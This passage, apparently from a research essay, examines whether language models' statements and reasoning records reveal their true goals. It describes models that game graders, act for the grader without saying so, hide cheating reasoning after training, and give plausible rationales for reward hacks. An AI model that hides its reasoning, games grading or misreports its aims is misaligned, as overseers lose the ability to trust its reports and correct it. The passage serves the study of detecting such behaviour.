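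A model's statements about its goals are less trustworthy, because it may make them to gain approval. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward this. If we saw only its final choice, we would conclude that it cared about users. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

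A record that doesn't mention the grader isn't reliable evidence of good aims either. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of their records but chose actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so in at least some cases the model acted for the grader without saying so. Rogero reports that training a model to avoid suspicious reasoning can teach it to disguise the reasoning while it continues to cheat. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of good aims if the model has had such training.

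A model can also describe its conduct in good faith and be wrong about it. Rogero cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman suggests that models often present an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. If a model believes its own account, it has a false belief about what the task permits and isn't knowingly pursuing a proxy. We can't tell from the rationale alone whether the model believes it or is making an excuse. It would help to show the model that the shortcut isn't legitimate, give it an alternative, and see whether it still takes the shortcut.

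One way to check a model's self-reports would be to ask it what it will do in a new situation, then ask a second model to predict the first model's choice after seeing its past behaviour. If the first model predicts its own choices better, its reports draw on information that its past behaviour doesn't reveal. If it does no better, we have no reason to trust its account of its goals over an informed observer's.
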